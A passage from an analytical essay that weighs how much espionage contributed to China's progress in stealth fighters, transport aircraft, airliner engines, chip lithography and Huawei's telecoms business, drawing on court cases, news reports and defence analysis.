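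There are no public measurements of the J-20's radar echo, so opinions of the aircraft vary widely. A 2025 opinion article in Asia Times, *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat*, likened the United States to Usain Bolt racing a child. General Kenneth Wilsbach, then head of US air forces in the Pacific, said in 2022 that the J-20 was nothing "to lose a lot of sleep over", but added that the Air Force had had little chance to assess it. In *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, Justin Bronk, an air power analyst at the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the early J-20 immature and the J-20A technologically mature. His judgement is better informed than most because he interviewed aircrew and officials for background, but readers cannot check it against data.

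### The engine

The engine was the Gillis' strongest evidence, and it has held up best. They report that China spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 on developing an engine for its combat aircraft. But the early J-20s flew on Russian engines that could not provide supercruise. China then fitted an older engine of its own as a stopgap while it worked on the WS-15, the engine intended for the J-20. A WS-15 exploded in a ground test in 2015. In November 2018, three of the four J-20s that performed at Zhuhai had gone back to Russian engines, which the Gillis took as a sign that the stopgap was unreliable.

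According to Newdick, series-built J-20s now mainly use the WS-10C, a version of the stopgap WS-10, so the aircraft no longer depends on Russian engines. The WS-15 has taken longer. A J-20A prototype reportedly flew with two of them in 2023, but the two J-20As that had appeared at Zhuhai by 4 December 2026 both had WS-10s. Newdick writes that it is unclear how widely the WS-15 is used in service. The Chinese may still have trouble with it, or they may consider the latest WS-10s good enough. The most powerful WS-10s reportedly produce 32,000 to 35,000 pounds of thrust, and WS-15 prototypes reportedly reached at least 36,000, with a goal of 40,000, though none of these figures comes from a public test.

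A difference of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can affect how a whole jet engine works, and a maker has to hold that precision on every engine it builds. China struggled to achieve this precision even on older fighters. The Chinese engines in its version of the Russian Su-27 at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every thirty hours, compared with every four hundred hours for the Russian original.

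China's engine makers still had to do this work, whatever Chinese spies learned about American engines. The engine, the part of the fighter that depends most on practice, came last, as the friction argument predicts. The $22 billion did not bring quick success, but it may well have paid for the testing that made the later WS-10s usable.

### Sensors, software and missiles

The Gillis' evidence on electronics was much thinner. They had little information about the J-20's radar or its ability to combine data from different sensors, so they judged both by its flight-control software. Chinese media had reported problems with that software. Sensor software is harder to write, so the brothers reasoned that China was unlikely to have succeeded with it.

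This assumes that one kind of aerospace software is a good guide to another, and that trouble with engines and airframes implies trouble with electronics. China's industry may not have developed so evenly. By late 2025, according to RUSI, every fighter type still in production in China had an AESA radar, which steers its beam electronically and resists jamming better than older types. Bronk also says Chinese air-defence missiles are more sophisticated than Russian ones because China has stronger electronics and software industries. That weakens the Gillis' argument that a civilian economy can do little for modern weapons, although Bronk is comparing China with Russia, not the United States.

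China's air-to-air missiles are the clearest evidence that part of its air power has reached the frontier. RUSI reports that the PL-15 and PL-17 have much longer ranges than their American and European equivalents. In May 2025 Pakistani pilots flying Chinese J-10C fighters used the PL-15's export version to shoot down at least one Indian Rafale, a modern French fighter. Bronk reports that Pakistani officials claimed a distance of 200 kilometres.

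Chinese engineers could have started from stolen missile data, but they can't have got the extra range by copying the shorter-range missiles. This counts against the forecast that China would stay behind at the top end, at least for missiles. It is weak evidence about the J-20's sensors, because the J-10C is a different and less stealthy aircraft. It is still speculation that the J-20A has a radar made with gallium nitride, a material that allows more power. *China's J-20A stealth fighter to make first airshow performance* (Li, 2026) describes improvements to the aircraft's electronics, but these claims come from a commentator in Chinese state media.

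### From fifty aircraft to several hundred

The growth of the J-20 fleet is easier to document. Newdick (2026), in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*, traces the outside estimates:

| Date | J-20s | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | About 50 | Aircraft built, probably with pre-production examples |
| Late 2022 | At least 200 | Aircraft received, based mainly on construction numbers |
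| Early 2023 | At least 150 | Front-line fleet |
| May 2024 | About 195 | Aircraft in air force units, based on satellite images |
| Mid-2025 | About 300 | Aircraft in service |
| Mid-2026 | About 500 | Aircraft delivered |

The last estimate, from Andreas Rupprecht, a longtime observer of Chinese military aviation, is hard to reconcile with the one before it. RUSI puts output at about 120 aircraft a year, up from 20 in 2020. At that rate, 300 aircraft in mid-2025 would have become roughly 420 a year later, fewer than Rupprecht estimates. The 2025 figure excluded new fighters awaiting delivery, which may explain the difference, but output could also have risen again or Rupprecht's figure could be too high.

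The production rate is uncertain too. 19FortyFive, a defence website, notes debate about the 120 figure, and Meta-Defense's *With 400 J-20, J-35, and J-16 produced each year* (2026) cites an estimate of 70 to 80 a year from the defence publisher Janes. At the Janes rate, the fleet would have grown from the satellite count of May 2024 to only about 350 aircraft by mid-2026. Even that is nearly twice the 185 F-22s in the US Air Force, of which 143 are assigned to combat units. The United States also has hundreds of F-35s, but they are spread around the world. Brigadier General Doug Wickert, who commands the Air Force's test wing at Edwards, predicted that by 2027 China would have five fifth-generation fighters for every three American ones stationed west of the international date line.

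Mass production matters to the Gillis' theory because it relies so heavily on the difficulty of manufacturing. A stealth aircraft can lose much of its advantage if the heads of three screws stick out by less than an eighth of an inch. A country that builds around a hundred such aircraft a year has either learned to work to something like that standard or decided to accept a lower one, and production figures don't show which. They do rule out the view of some Western observers in 2010 that the J-20 was only a technology demonstrator.

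The brothers also cited China's trouble with less advanced fighters, noting that it bought 24 Su-35s from Russia in 2016 after years of building its own versions of an earlier aircraft from the same family. RUSI estimates that by the end of 2025 China had probably received around 450 J-16s, an advanced Chinese member of that family, and was making about 100 a year. In *Russian and Chinese Combat Air Trends* (2020), Bronk already expected China to become the leading source of non-Western combat aircraft and said technology might start to flow from China to Russia.

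### Time and money

Gilli and Gilli found that stolen designs saved China little time. The F-22 became operational about twenty years after its programme began, and China took about as long with the J-20, which it commissioned in the autumn of 2017.

But the United States started with more experience. Its engineers had been working on stealth since the 1970s and had already built the F-117, while China had built only old Soviet designs. Counting from the first serious stealth work, the United States took about thirty years to field the F-22, and China took about twenty to field a fighter in the same class. China also fielded the J-20 sooner than some had expected. Saunders and Wiseman (2011), in *Buy, Build, or Steal*, a study for the US National Defense University, thought technical problems would delay its deployment until about 2020.

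So China probably saved time by coming second, though the dates can't show that theft was the reason. Much of the science was public. In 1962 a Soviet physicist published an explanation of how to reduce radar reflections, and American engineering professors had been publishing technical work on stealth since the 1980s. Simply knowing that a stealth fighter could work was also useful.

The Gillis put the J-20 at $100 million to $120 million and the F-22 at about $143 million. They miscalculated the saving as 14 to 20 per cent, when these figures give 16 to 30 per cent. The larger saving weakens the claim that copying saves little money, but even the lower J-20 figure is about 70 per cent of the F-22's price.

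The $110 million estimate is weakly supported. The brothers took it from Gabe Collins and Andrew Erickson, who called it a reasonable assumption. According to The Diplomat's *At What Cost Stealth* (2011), Erickson was already using the figure in January 2011, the month of the J-20's first flight, when there was no production line to base it on. The article predicted that price would limit the J-20 more than anything else. Erickson had assumed China would build 20 aircraft a year, and it now builds several times as many.

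Unit prices also depend on how many aircraft a country buys. *The F-22 Acquisition Program* (Niemi, 2012) gives an early estimate of $122.8 million for each F-22, excluding $19.5 billion in development costs. The estimate assumed the Air Force would buy about 650 aircraft, but it bought fewer than 200. If it had bought all 650, each F-22 might have cost little more than the J-20 supposedly does. Comparing development costs would better test whether copying saved money, but China's figures are not public.

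The Gillis' last piece of evidence on cost is the US Air Force's 2017 estimate for resuming production of the F-22, which had stopped in 2011. Restarting would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the cost of buying 194 aircraft. If the country that designed the F-22 would have to spend that much to make it again, a thief with only some of the drawings would presumably have to spend far more.

### China's other sources of knowledge

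China learned much of what it knows about fighters without hacking anyone. Gilli and Gilli list access to Rolls-Royce turbofan engines in the 1970s, Israeli help with fighter design, electronics and radar in the 1980s, and a look at American F-16s through Pakistan. Russia was probably the most important source. It licensed production of the Su-27 and sent experts to teach Chinese workers how to assemble the plane and make its key materials, which passed on tacit knowledge that stolen files don't contain.

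In 2004 China broke the agreement and began making its own version. Russia had good reason to call this copying, but the Chinese had learned from aircraft and training they had paid for. Saunders and Wiseman found that, throughout the industry's history, firms often combined purchases, their own development and espionage in a single aircraft.

In 2011 Saunders and Wiseman expected China to rely on its own research and more espionage, because Western governments would not sell it advanced military technology and Russia was becoming reluctant to do so. If they were right about access, new foreign licences can't explain much of the progress since then. Earlier licences still matter, because they gave later programmes a trained workforce and a greater ability to absorb foreign technology.

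The timing of the known thefts gives little sign that they were decisive for the J-20. The programme was about a decade old at the time of the 2007 intrusion, and the aircraft was flying by January 2011. Files taken in 2007 or 2009 could have influenced details, and later ones could have influenced the changes Chengdu made before production. But nothing in the public record shows the programme speeding up after a theft. The sharpest acceleration came after 2020, when output rose about sixfold, and investment in factories seems a much likelier cause of that than files stolen a decade earlier.

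Together with the canards and the long wait for an engine, this suggests that theft contributed modestly to the J-20. It may have spared Chengdu some failed experiments or shown its engineers what performance to aim for. However, a Chinese engineer's account of how the files were used could easily change that judgement.

### The J-35 and the F-35

The J-35 is more likely to be a copy. It looks very much like the American F-35, and Su's group was stealing F-35 data at about the time the J-35's forerunner, the FC-31, first flew in 2012. The J-35's maker, the state company AVIC, says it designed the aircraft itself. *China's J-35A stealth fighter arrives in Zhuhai for first-ever static display* (Sun, 2026), a Chinese state media report, repeats that claim.

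The J-35's likeness to the F-35 doesn't prove copying by itself, since both aircraft have to be stealthy, carry their weapons inside the body and fit on a ship. The J-35 also has two engines where the F-35 has one, so its designers had to arrange the rear half differently. Neither side has published the drawings or code needed to compare details that depend less on the shared requirements.

If stolen F-35 data did help, it did not produce a finished aircraft quickly. RUSI judged that the J-35 was almost certainly still in low-rate production in late 2025, some thirteen years after the FC-31's first flight. Part of that delay was probably not technical, because AVIC spent years developing the aircraft without a firm order from the Chinese armed forces. Bronk expects the J-35's electronics and weapons to draw on experience with the J-20, so even a design that began with stolen shapes would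 now owe much to Chinese work.

The naval version, the J-35, shows how far China has moved from the position the Gillis described. They wrote that the J-15, China's carrier fighter at the time, could take off from its ship's ramp only with half its fuel or with four missiles, because its engines were too weak. In September 2025 the Chinese navy showed J-35s taking off by catapult from the *Fujian*, its newest carrier.

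### The Y-20 and the C-17

Among the Chinese aircraft that might have benefited from theft, the Y-20, a large military transport, has the best-documented link, because Su's group took so many files on the C-17, which does a similar job. The timing is also plausible. The conspiracy began in October 2008 and the Y-20 first flew in January 2013, so drawings could have arrived while Chinese engineers were still settling details.

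Stolen files may be more useful for building a transport than a stealth fighter. A transport does not have to hide from radar, so it does not need special coatings or as precise an outer surface. The C-17 was also a mature design from the 1980s, and even a late copy of a transport can serve for decades.

Even so, the evidence shows only that China had the opportunity to copy. High wings, four engines and T-shaped tails are common on military transports, including the Russian Il-76, which China had operated for years. A serious comparison would examine less obvious design choices, such as the structure of the wing or how the cargo floor carries loads. China planned to open the hold of the newer Y-20B to visitors at Zhuhai in December 2026, which may give outsiders a little more to compare. Theft could have saved China years on the Y-20 or only some testing, and there is no good basis for choosing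 between these until someone makes that comparison.

### Aircraft with no known original

In December 2024 photographs appeared of two new Chinese combat aircraft that resemble no foreign aircraft in service. The larger one, which Western analysts call the J-36, is roughly triangular, with three engines and no tail. The other, known as the J-50 or J-XDS, is about the size of an F-22. RUSI thinks both are clearly meant to be stealthy against a wide range of radars, and that the J-36 probably has very long range and room for large missiles inside. These are inferences from photographs, since China has published no performance figures.

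The Gillis attribute the J-20's canards to China's weak flight-control software. If they are right, flying two tailless aircraft suggests that the software has improved a great deal. A tail fin keeps an aircraft pointing straight, but it also adds to the radar echo from the side. Without one, the software has to keep the aircraft steady by constantly moving other surfaces. The J-36's third engine may indicate that China's engines still lag, since more powerful ones might have allowed it to use only two.

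It is hard to be sure that the two Chinese designs are original, because the United States is developing its own next-generation fighter, the F-47, and hackers could have sought its designs. But there is no public evidence that they obtained them, and there was no finished aircraft for China to copy. The Chinese designs are therefore evidence against the warning that relying on theft would weaken China's own innovation. That evidence is not decisive, because prototypes often fail and nobody knows how much the teams that designed these ones relied on theft. RUSI expects China to have a small number of next-generation aircraft by 2030. If China fields them before the F-47 enters service, the United States will have to catch up.

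## Where has China had access to foreign secrets and still not caught up?

Theft, investment and lawful learning were each present in many of China's successes, so looking only at the successes cannot separate their effects. A better check is to look at industries where China had similar advantages and still trails. If stolen files, money and foreign partners were enough, China should have caught up there too.

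If China still lags after stealing secrets, the theft was not enough to close the gap, but the gap might have been wider without it. A failure also means little unless China obtained real secrets and tried hard to use them. China has certainly tried to build civil jet engines and the machines that print advanced chips, but the evidence that it obtained important secrets is stronger for engines than for the chipmaking machines.

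### Hackers and the C919

The Chinese state company COMAC builds the C919, a single-aisle airliner, to compete with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. In December 2009, according to GE Aerospace, COMAC chose the LEAP-1C as the aircraft's only Western engine. CFM International, a joint venture of GE and the French company Safran, makes the engine. COMAC supplied the pylon that holds the engine to the wing, and the partners designed the engine and pylon together, so Chinese engineers had lawful contact with the project from the start.

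The hacking began a month later. Roll Call's *Underground hackers and spies helped China steal jet secrets* (2019) describes a report by the American security firm CrowdStrike, which named the hackers Turbine Panda and linked them to the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security. They targeted Capstone Turbine, a Los Angeles maker of gas turbines, in January 2010, and Ametek, Honeywell and Safran by 2015. The American charges of October 2018, which HSToday reprinted, also list parts makers in Arizona, Massachusetts and Oregon as targets, and name two insiders whom the ministry recruited to help it hack Safran. One Safran employee in Suzhou installed malware from a USB drive. These are allegations, and CrowdStrike expected that many of the hackers would never be jailed.

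CrowdStrike believed the spying had very probably helped the makers of the CJ-1000AX, a Chinese engine for the C919, "knocking several years and potentially billions of dollars off of its development time", according to Computer Weekly's *Researchers reveal the cyber campaign that built China's new airliner*. CrowdStrike pointed to similarities between the CJ-1000AX and the LEAP-1C in their dimensions and fan blades.

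The two engines' similar dimensions are weak evidence of copying, since both have to suit the same aircraft. The fan blades are, if anything, evidence against close copying. AirInsight describes the Chinese fan as having eighteen titanium blades. The LEAP's fan also has eighteen, a number anyone can count from outside, but they are made of carbon-fibre composite, which is lighter.

Xu Yanjun, an intelligence officer and deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch, was looking for information on composite fans. Xu invited Western aviation experts to China, often on the pretext of a university lecture, and paid them. The US Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes* describes how a GE Aviation employee gave such a talk in 2017. In January 2018 Xu asked the employee for "system specification, design process" information. GE was by then working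 with the FBI, and the employee sent a two-page document. Xu went to Belgium for a meeting that April and was arrested there. A US jury convicted Xu in 2021, and a court imposed a 20-year sentence the next year. Biden (2024) commuted the sentence in *Executive Grant of Clemency*. Fox News' *Biden commutes nearly 1,500 sentences, pardons 39* reports that Xu's release was part of a prisoner swap.

The jury convicted Xu of conspiracy and attempt, so the case doesn't show that China obtained the fan technology. It is better evidence of what China still lacked, because a Chinese intelligence officer was still asking how GE designed its fan more than two years after the hacking alleged in the 2018 charges ended. A jury also convicted Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer in GE's power business, of conspiring to steal GE's secrets for China's benefit, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former GE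 Power Engineer Convicted of Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage*.

### The engine that China still imports

Every C919 in airline service still flies with the LEAP-1C. The planned replacement is the CJ-1000A, from the state-owned Aero Engine Corporation of China (AECC). *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that the engine has passed most of its airworthiness tests and may get its Chinese certificate in 2027 or 2028. Test flights on the C919 would follow. A new engine changes the loads on the airframe and the airflow over the wing, so the regulator has to check the aircraft again. AECC is aiming for 7 per cent lower fuel consumption than the LEAP-1C, but no airline has yet been able to test that.

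The programme is very late. AECC originally aimed for service in 2020, and industry analysts now expect 2028 to 2030 at the earliest, according to *Auf Luftfahrtschau in Zhuhai wird Neues zum C919-Triebwerk erwartet* (2026), from the German site airliners.de. CFM launched the LEAP in December 2009 and had the first version in airline service in August 2016, less than seven years later. *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine* (Kok, 2026) dates China's effort from 2016, so even entry into service in 2028 would mean twelve years of work. CrowdStrike put the start soon after the 2009 deal, which would make it about eighteen years. GE and Safran had decades of experience to build on, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure how much time copying saves. But even if theft did save several years, the programme has still taken far longer than the LEAP did.

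The delay has hurt COMAC. The United States suspended exports of the LEAP-1C for about two months in 2025. COMAC had hoped to deliver up to 75 C919s that year, but ch-aviation counts only 15. The site also blames a shortage of workers, so engines were not the only problem.

The rest of the C919 seems to be in better shape. *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) reports that European flight tests are nearly over, but there is no certification date. The airframe also has many Western parts, but its progress suggests that the engine is a particular obstacle and that COMAC is not generally incompetent.

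### What makes an engine hard to copy

Kok's sources name advanced materials as the hardest barrier. The engine's turbine blades must withstand 1,600°C and forces of 10 to 30 tonnes for thousands of hours. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals and tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between them under heat and load. Foundries therefore cool the mould slowly from one end so that a single crystal grows through the whole blade. They also leave fine air channels inside the blade and add a ceramic coating, because the surrounding gas can be hotter than the metal's melting point.

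A stolen drawing can show the shape of the channels and the recipe for the alloy, but a foundry still needs practice to produce good blades every time. Mayur Patel of the aviation data firm OAG told Kok that China struggles to make single-crystal alloys and heat-resistant ceramic composites consistently at scale.

China's progress with fighter engines helps it less with airliner engines than one might expect. Li Hanming, an independent aviation analyst, told Kok that military engines fly less often, get more maintenance and can burn more fuel. An airline needs an engine that runs almost every day for years. Certification tests some of this reliability by feeding the engine ice, water and birds, but no test programme can reproduce a decade of airline service.

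The LEAP shows how much engineers learn after an engine is certified. CFM International's *CFM Secures Certification for LEAP-1B Durability Upgrades* (2026) announced a new turbine kit for the version that powers the Boeing 737 Max. The kit doubles the time the engine can stay on the wing in hot, harsh places. By then, CFM had shipped more than 10,000 LEAPs, which had flown more than 100 million hours. Even if hackers had copied every LEAP file in 2015, they would not have found this solution, because CFM had not yet developed it.

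### How a machine prints a chip

A chip has many layers, and a lithography machine prints the pattern for each one. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), usually at 193 nanometres for advanced work. A shorter wavelength can print finer lines.

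An EUV machine makes its own light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning each drop into a hot gas that gives off EUV. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors direct the light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern. More mirrors shrink the reflected pattern and project it onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The wafer then moves and the machine prints the next area. Each new layer has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres or less.

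Small flaws in the mirrors greatly reduce the light that reaches the wafer. Even very good mirrors reflect only about 70 per cent of EUV light, so just under 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰) remains after ten of them. If each reflected 65 per cent, the wafer would get less than half as much light. Someone who stole a drawing of a 70 per cent mirror would still have to learn how to polish and coat one. Much of the necessary skill is also outside ASML, which buys its mirrors from the German company Zeiss and its lasers from another German firm, Trumpf, so a thief would have to steal from several companies and learn the skills of each.

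### ASML's secrets and its former staff

The best-known theft from ASML was of software. In 2018 a California jury found that XTAL, a company founded by former employees of an ASML subsidiary, had stolen ASML's trade secrets, and the court later awarded ASML $845 million. The software adjusts the pattern on a mask to allow for distortions in printing. It is valuable, but a thief couldn't learn from it how to build ASML's machines. ASML rejected press accounts of a Chinese government plot, although it later linked XTAL to a Beijing company, Dongfang Jingyuan. In 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology, but said the loss was not material to its business.

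Neither case shows that China obtained the design of an EUV machine, so lithography is a weaker test than the jet engine of how much stolen files help.

China's recruitment of former ASML staff may have mattered more. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that scientists in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine. According to TechSpot, it filled nearly a whole factory floor and could produce EUV light, but had made no working chips. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) reports that the builders included former ASML engineers, who worked under false names and used parts from older ASML machines. StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors* adds that such parts were available second-hand and that the government wants the prototype to produce working chips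 by 2028.

It is normally legal to hire a rival's former engineer or to take apart a machine one has bought. Hiring becomes technology theft if the engineer hands over files or secrets that the old employer still protects. The false names suggest that somebody wanted to hide the recruitment, but they don't show what the engineers disclosed. Buying parts in breach of export controls would be illegal, but not theft.

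An experienced engineer brings tacit knowledge that a stolen file lacks. If the Shenzhen machine eventually works, it will count against the forecast that China will stay behind at the top end. It may also support the sceptics' view that the most valuable knowledge is in people's heads.

In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it said was 90 per cent Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) identifies power and long-term stability as the main problems. The source produces 15 watts, while ASML's machines use several hundred. After reflecting off ten mirrors, less than half a watt of the Chinese light would reach the wafer, so printing would be slow.

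The company promises a commercial product in three to five years. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks the publicity may be meant to persuade Washington that its export controls are pointless. Ahn also recalled China announcing a DUV machine years ago, but had not yet heard of its use in mass production.

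That comparison has become less discouraging for China. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that the country has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, which sharpen the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at five lithography machines a year, against 130 for ASML. Still, moving beyond prototypes in this older technology is what one would expect if copying were slow rather than impossible.

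### Why both fields are slow

Jet engines and EUV machines both depend on very precise parts and on skills that come mostly from practice. There are also very few firms to learn from, so China has few places to recruit experienced engineers, and foreign governments can easily cut off sales. Kok cites a US congressional commission's finding that only three companies in the world produce commercial jet engines, although many countries make good military ones.

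Export controls therefore explain part of the gap, along with the difficulty of copying. But controls restrict lawful supply much more than they restrict hacking. If stolen files were a good substitute for buying the product, the 2025 engine ban would have mattered much less.

Slow feedback may be the hardest problem to solve with money. An engine maker finds many faults only after years of airline service, but airlines don't want an engine without a service record. Chip factories also have reason to avoid an untested lithography machine, which may ruin expensive wafers. A newcomer needs customers who will put up with an inferior product while it improves. China's state-owned airlines and chipmakers might do so, and export controls give them a good reason to. The controls may be slowing China now while helping its suppliers get the experience they need.

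### Lasting friction or only delay?

Japi (2026), in *Why Jet Engines Aren't "Made In China"*, argues that China does best at producing mature technologies on a huge scale, and notes that its jet engines still trail the West's after some fifty years of work. Shukor Yusof, an aviation analyst whom Kok interviewed, thinks China will eventually build a safe and reliable engine. Richard Aboulafia, an aerospace consultant, asks whether it will be as reliable as Western engines and how soon Western firms will launch better ones. Both could be right, since China could build a sound engine that is still a generation behind. That would end its dependence on foreign engines without catching it up with the West.

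Whether C919s can fly on the CJ-1000A for several years with about as much time between overhauls as the LEAP allows is a better test of the engine than a Chinese certificate, because the hardest lessons come after certification. Patel expects mass production around 2030, so good evidence is unlikely before about 2035. For lithography, the real test is a factory that prints chips in volume on Chinese EUV machines, though working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028 would be an encouraging sign for China. Langdao Silex plans to have its light source ready for commercial use between late 2029 and late 2031, while Jo's experts doubt that a viable machine will exist before about 2036. If China has neither a competitive engine nor a usable EUV machine by then, it will be hard to argue that it is only delayed.

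## Was Huawei built on stolen technology?

China has caught up in telecoms, unlike in jet engines and chipmaking machines. Huawei, based in Shenzhen, is the world's biggest supplier of equipment for wireless networks, according to *Racketeering conspiracy trial against Chinese tech giant Huawei begins in New York* (Neumeister, 2026). The US government says theft helped it get there, and in November 2026 a Brooklyn jury found Huawei guilty of conspiring to steal trade secrets. The trial left largely open how much Huawei gained from theft.

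### The Brooklyn verdict

*Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) reports that the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, some of which concerned bank fraud and business in Iran. The jury acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, and of conspiracy to obstruct justice. Huawei plans to appeal. Sentencing is set for September 2027, according to *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial* (Ganglani, 2026).

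After the verdict, a senior official said that Huawei had "built its global empire on a foundation of fraud, theft, and deception", according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). The jury's decision was narrower than that claim, because a conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. The verdict doesn't show which of the alleged thefts the jurors believed took place, or the value of what Huawei took.

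The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2020) describes those thefts at length. Prosecutors later replaced it with a version that dropped two fraud counts, according to MLex's *Huawei faces fourth superseding indictment in US racketeering case* (2026). Cisco, the American router maker, sued Huawei in 2003 for copying its source code, and a neutral expert found that Huawei had copied parts of it, including one routine almost unchanged. Of all the episodes, this is the clearest case of theft producing something Huawei could sell, because code is codified knowledge and a copy runs as well as the original. But Huawei sold routers containing the copied code in the United States for only about nine months before Cisco complained and Huawei agreed to recall them.

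Other episodes are better evidence that Huawei tried to take technology than that it benefited. In March 2003 an engineer at an Illinois company, evidently Motorola, emailed Huawei's founder a confidential 50-page specification for a base station, the radio equipment that connects phones to a network. In 2004 a Huawei engineer photographed the circuits of a competitor's device in the middle of the night at a Chicago trade show. The engineer's badge gave the employer's name as "Weihua". Neumeister reports that Huawei's lawyer told the jury the company promptly fired the engineer. Neither episode has been traced to a known Huawei product.

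Prosecutors put a figure on Huawei's gain from one theft. In September 2009 a small company, apparently Quintel, showed Huawei its antenna technology under a confidentiality agreement. Less than six weeks later Huawei's American research arm filed a patent application that relied on that technology. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei earned about $22 million from products containing it between 2009 and 2016. Huawei's revenue in 2015 alone was about $60 billion. The antennas may have helped to sell other equipment, so the total gain may have been more than $22 million, but this theft could not account for a company of Huawei's size.

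The government's broader claim is therefore hard to accept on this evidence. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York asserted in *Chinese Telecommunications Conglomerate Huawei and Subsidiaries Charged in Racketeering Conspiracy* that theft let Huawei "drastically cut its research and development costs". Huawei's lawyer replied at the trial that much of the supposedly secret material was already public, and that Huawei had paid billions of dollars in licence fees, three-quarters of it to American companies. A defence lawyer's figures also need checking, but if they are roughly right, Huawei spent far more on lawful access to foreign technology than it earned from the antennas.

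### T-Mobile's robot

The best account of what Huawei's engineers did with stolen information comes from a separate case in Seattle, because prosecutors quoted the engineers' emails. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2019) concerns Tappy, a robot that the phone company T-Mobile built to test new handsets. Tappy touched the screen as a customer would and recorded errors and delays. Law360's *Huawei Trial In Wash. Again Delayed, Till 2027* reports that the court has again postponed the criminal trial, so the indictment's claims are still allegations.

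Huawei's phones were failing unusually often in tests by T-Mobile's robot, Tappy, so in 2012 Huawei began building its own robot. T-Mobile refused to sell or license Tappy. Huawei engineers in China then sent lists of questions to American colleagues who had access to T-Mobile's laboratory, and the colleagues sent back photographs they were forbidden to take. In May 2013 one of the engineers flew in from China and twice entered the laboratory without permission. Later that month an employee carried a robot arm out in a laptop bag, and the visiting engineer measured and photographed it overnight.

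Lindsay had argued that Chinese hackers were cut off from the people who could use what they stole. At Huawei, the people building the robot decided what to collect, and they still struggled. In April 2013, after months of photographs and answers, an employee in the United States wrote that the two companies' robots gave very different test results. The employee thought the main reason was software, on which T-Mobile had spent much more than on hardware. They advised headquarters to send someone for "hands-on experience", in other words to acquire tacit knowledge. The arm that a Huawei employee took the following month was the easiest part to measure and probably not the main problem.

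The friction argument fits this episode well, although the emails don't show how good Huawei's robot eventually became. The courts have not found much measurable gain either. In 2017 a Seattle jury in T-Mobile's civil suit found that Huawei had misappropriated trade secrets, but the $4.8 million it awarded was all for breach of contract. A Texas jury found that Huawei had misappropriated the secrets of CNEX Labs, a start-up, but awarded nothing, according to the law firm Orrick. Juries may refuse damages because a victim cannot prove its loss, so these verdicts don't show that the secrets were worthless.

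The Next Web's *Huawei’s US racketeering trial opens with prosecutors calling it a criminal enterprise* (2026) pointed out that the government's exhibits were router code and a phone-testing robot, "not a stolen breakthrough". But prosecutors charge what they can prove, and the most valuable thefts may have left less evidence.

One allegation suggests that the known cases are incomplete. Both indictments allege that in July 2013 Huawei began paying bonuses to employees who obtained competitors' confidential information, and that a special group reviewed the submissions and rewarded the most valuable ones each month. Huawei's American subsidiary told its staff that its own rules forbade this, but did not tell them that the parent company had ended the scheme. A formal scheme is difficult to reconcile with Huawei's defence that a few employees misbehaved. It would also have made the material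 easier to absorb, since someone had to read it to judge its value. What the scheme collected is unknown.

### Nortel's files

The theft that people most often blame for Huawei's rise, the hacking of Nortel, has never come before a court. Nortel, a Canadian company, was one of the world's leading makers of network equipment in 2000. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that hackers who appeared to be in China had been inside Nortel's network since at least 2000. They used the passwords of seven senior managers, including the chief executive, to take technical papers, research reports, business plans and emails. Nortel discovered the intrusion in 2004 but did little to end it, according to Brian Shields, who led the internal investigation. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 2009.

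Shields believes that Huawei benefited, and Huawei denies it. Nobody has published a comparison that matches a stolen Nortel document to a Huawei product. The timing is suggestive, because Huawei was growing quickly while the hackers had access. But Huawei also hired former Nortel engineers after Nortel collapsed, including Wen Tong, who had led research at Nortel and later led Huawei's work on 5G. Any resemblance between the two companies' later technology could come from people like Tong, who lawfully brought their experience to Huawei.

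A University of Ottawa team led by Jonathan Calof studied why Nortel failed and in 2014 blamed its management. Nortel had grown arrogant, spent heavily on acquisitions and stopped responding to its customers, who eventually doubted that it would survive. These findings weaken the popular claim that Chinese hackers caused Nortel's collapse. But the team didn't trace what the hackers took or who read it, so its study is little help in judging whether the files helped Huawei. Nortel's bankruptcy helped Huawei either way by removing a competitor.

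### Research, patents and state money

Huawei's annual reports show an enormous investment in research:

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Research and development (billion yuan) | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 395.0 | 59.6 | 15.1% |
| 2016 | 521.6 | 76.4 | 14.6% |
| 2017 | 603.6 | 89.7 | 14.9% |
| 2018 | 721.2 | 101.5 | 14.1% |
| 2019 | 858.8 | 131.7 | 15.3% |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 141.9 | 15.9% |
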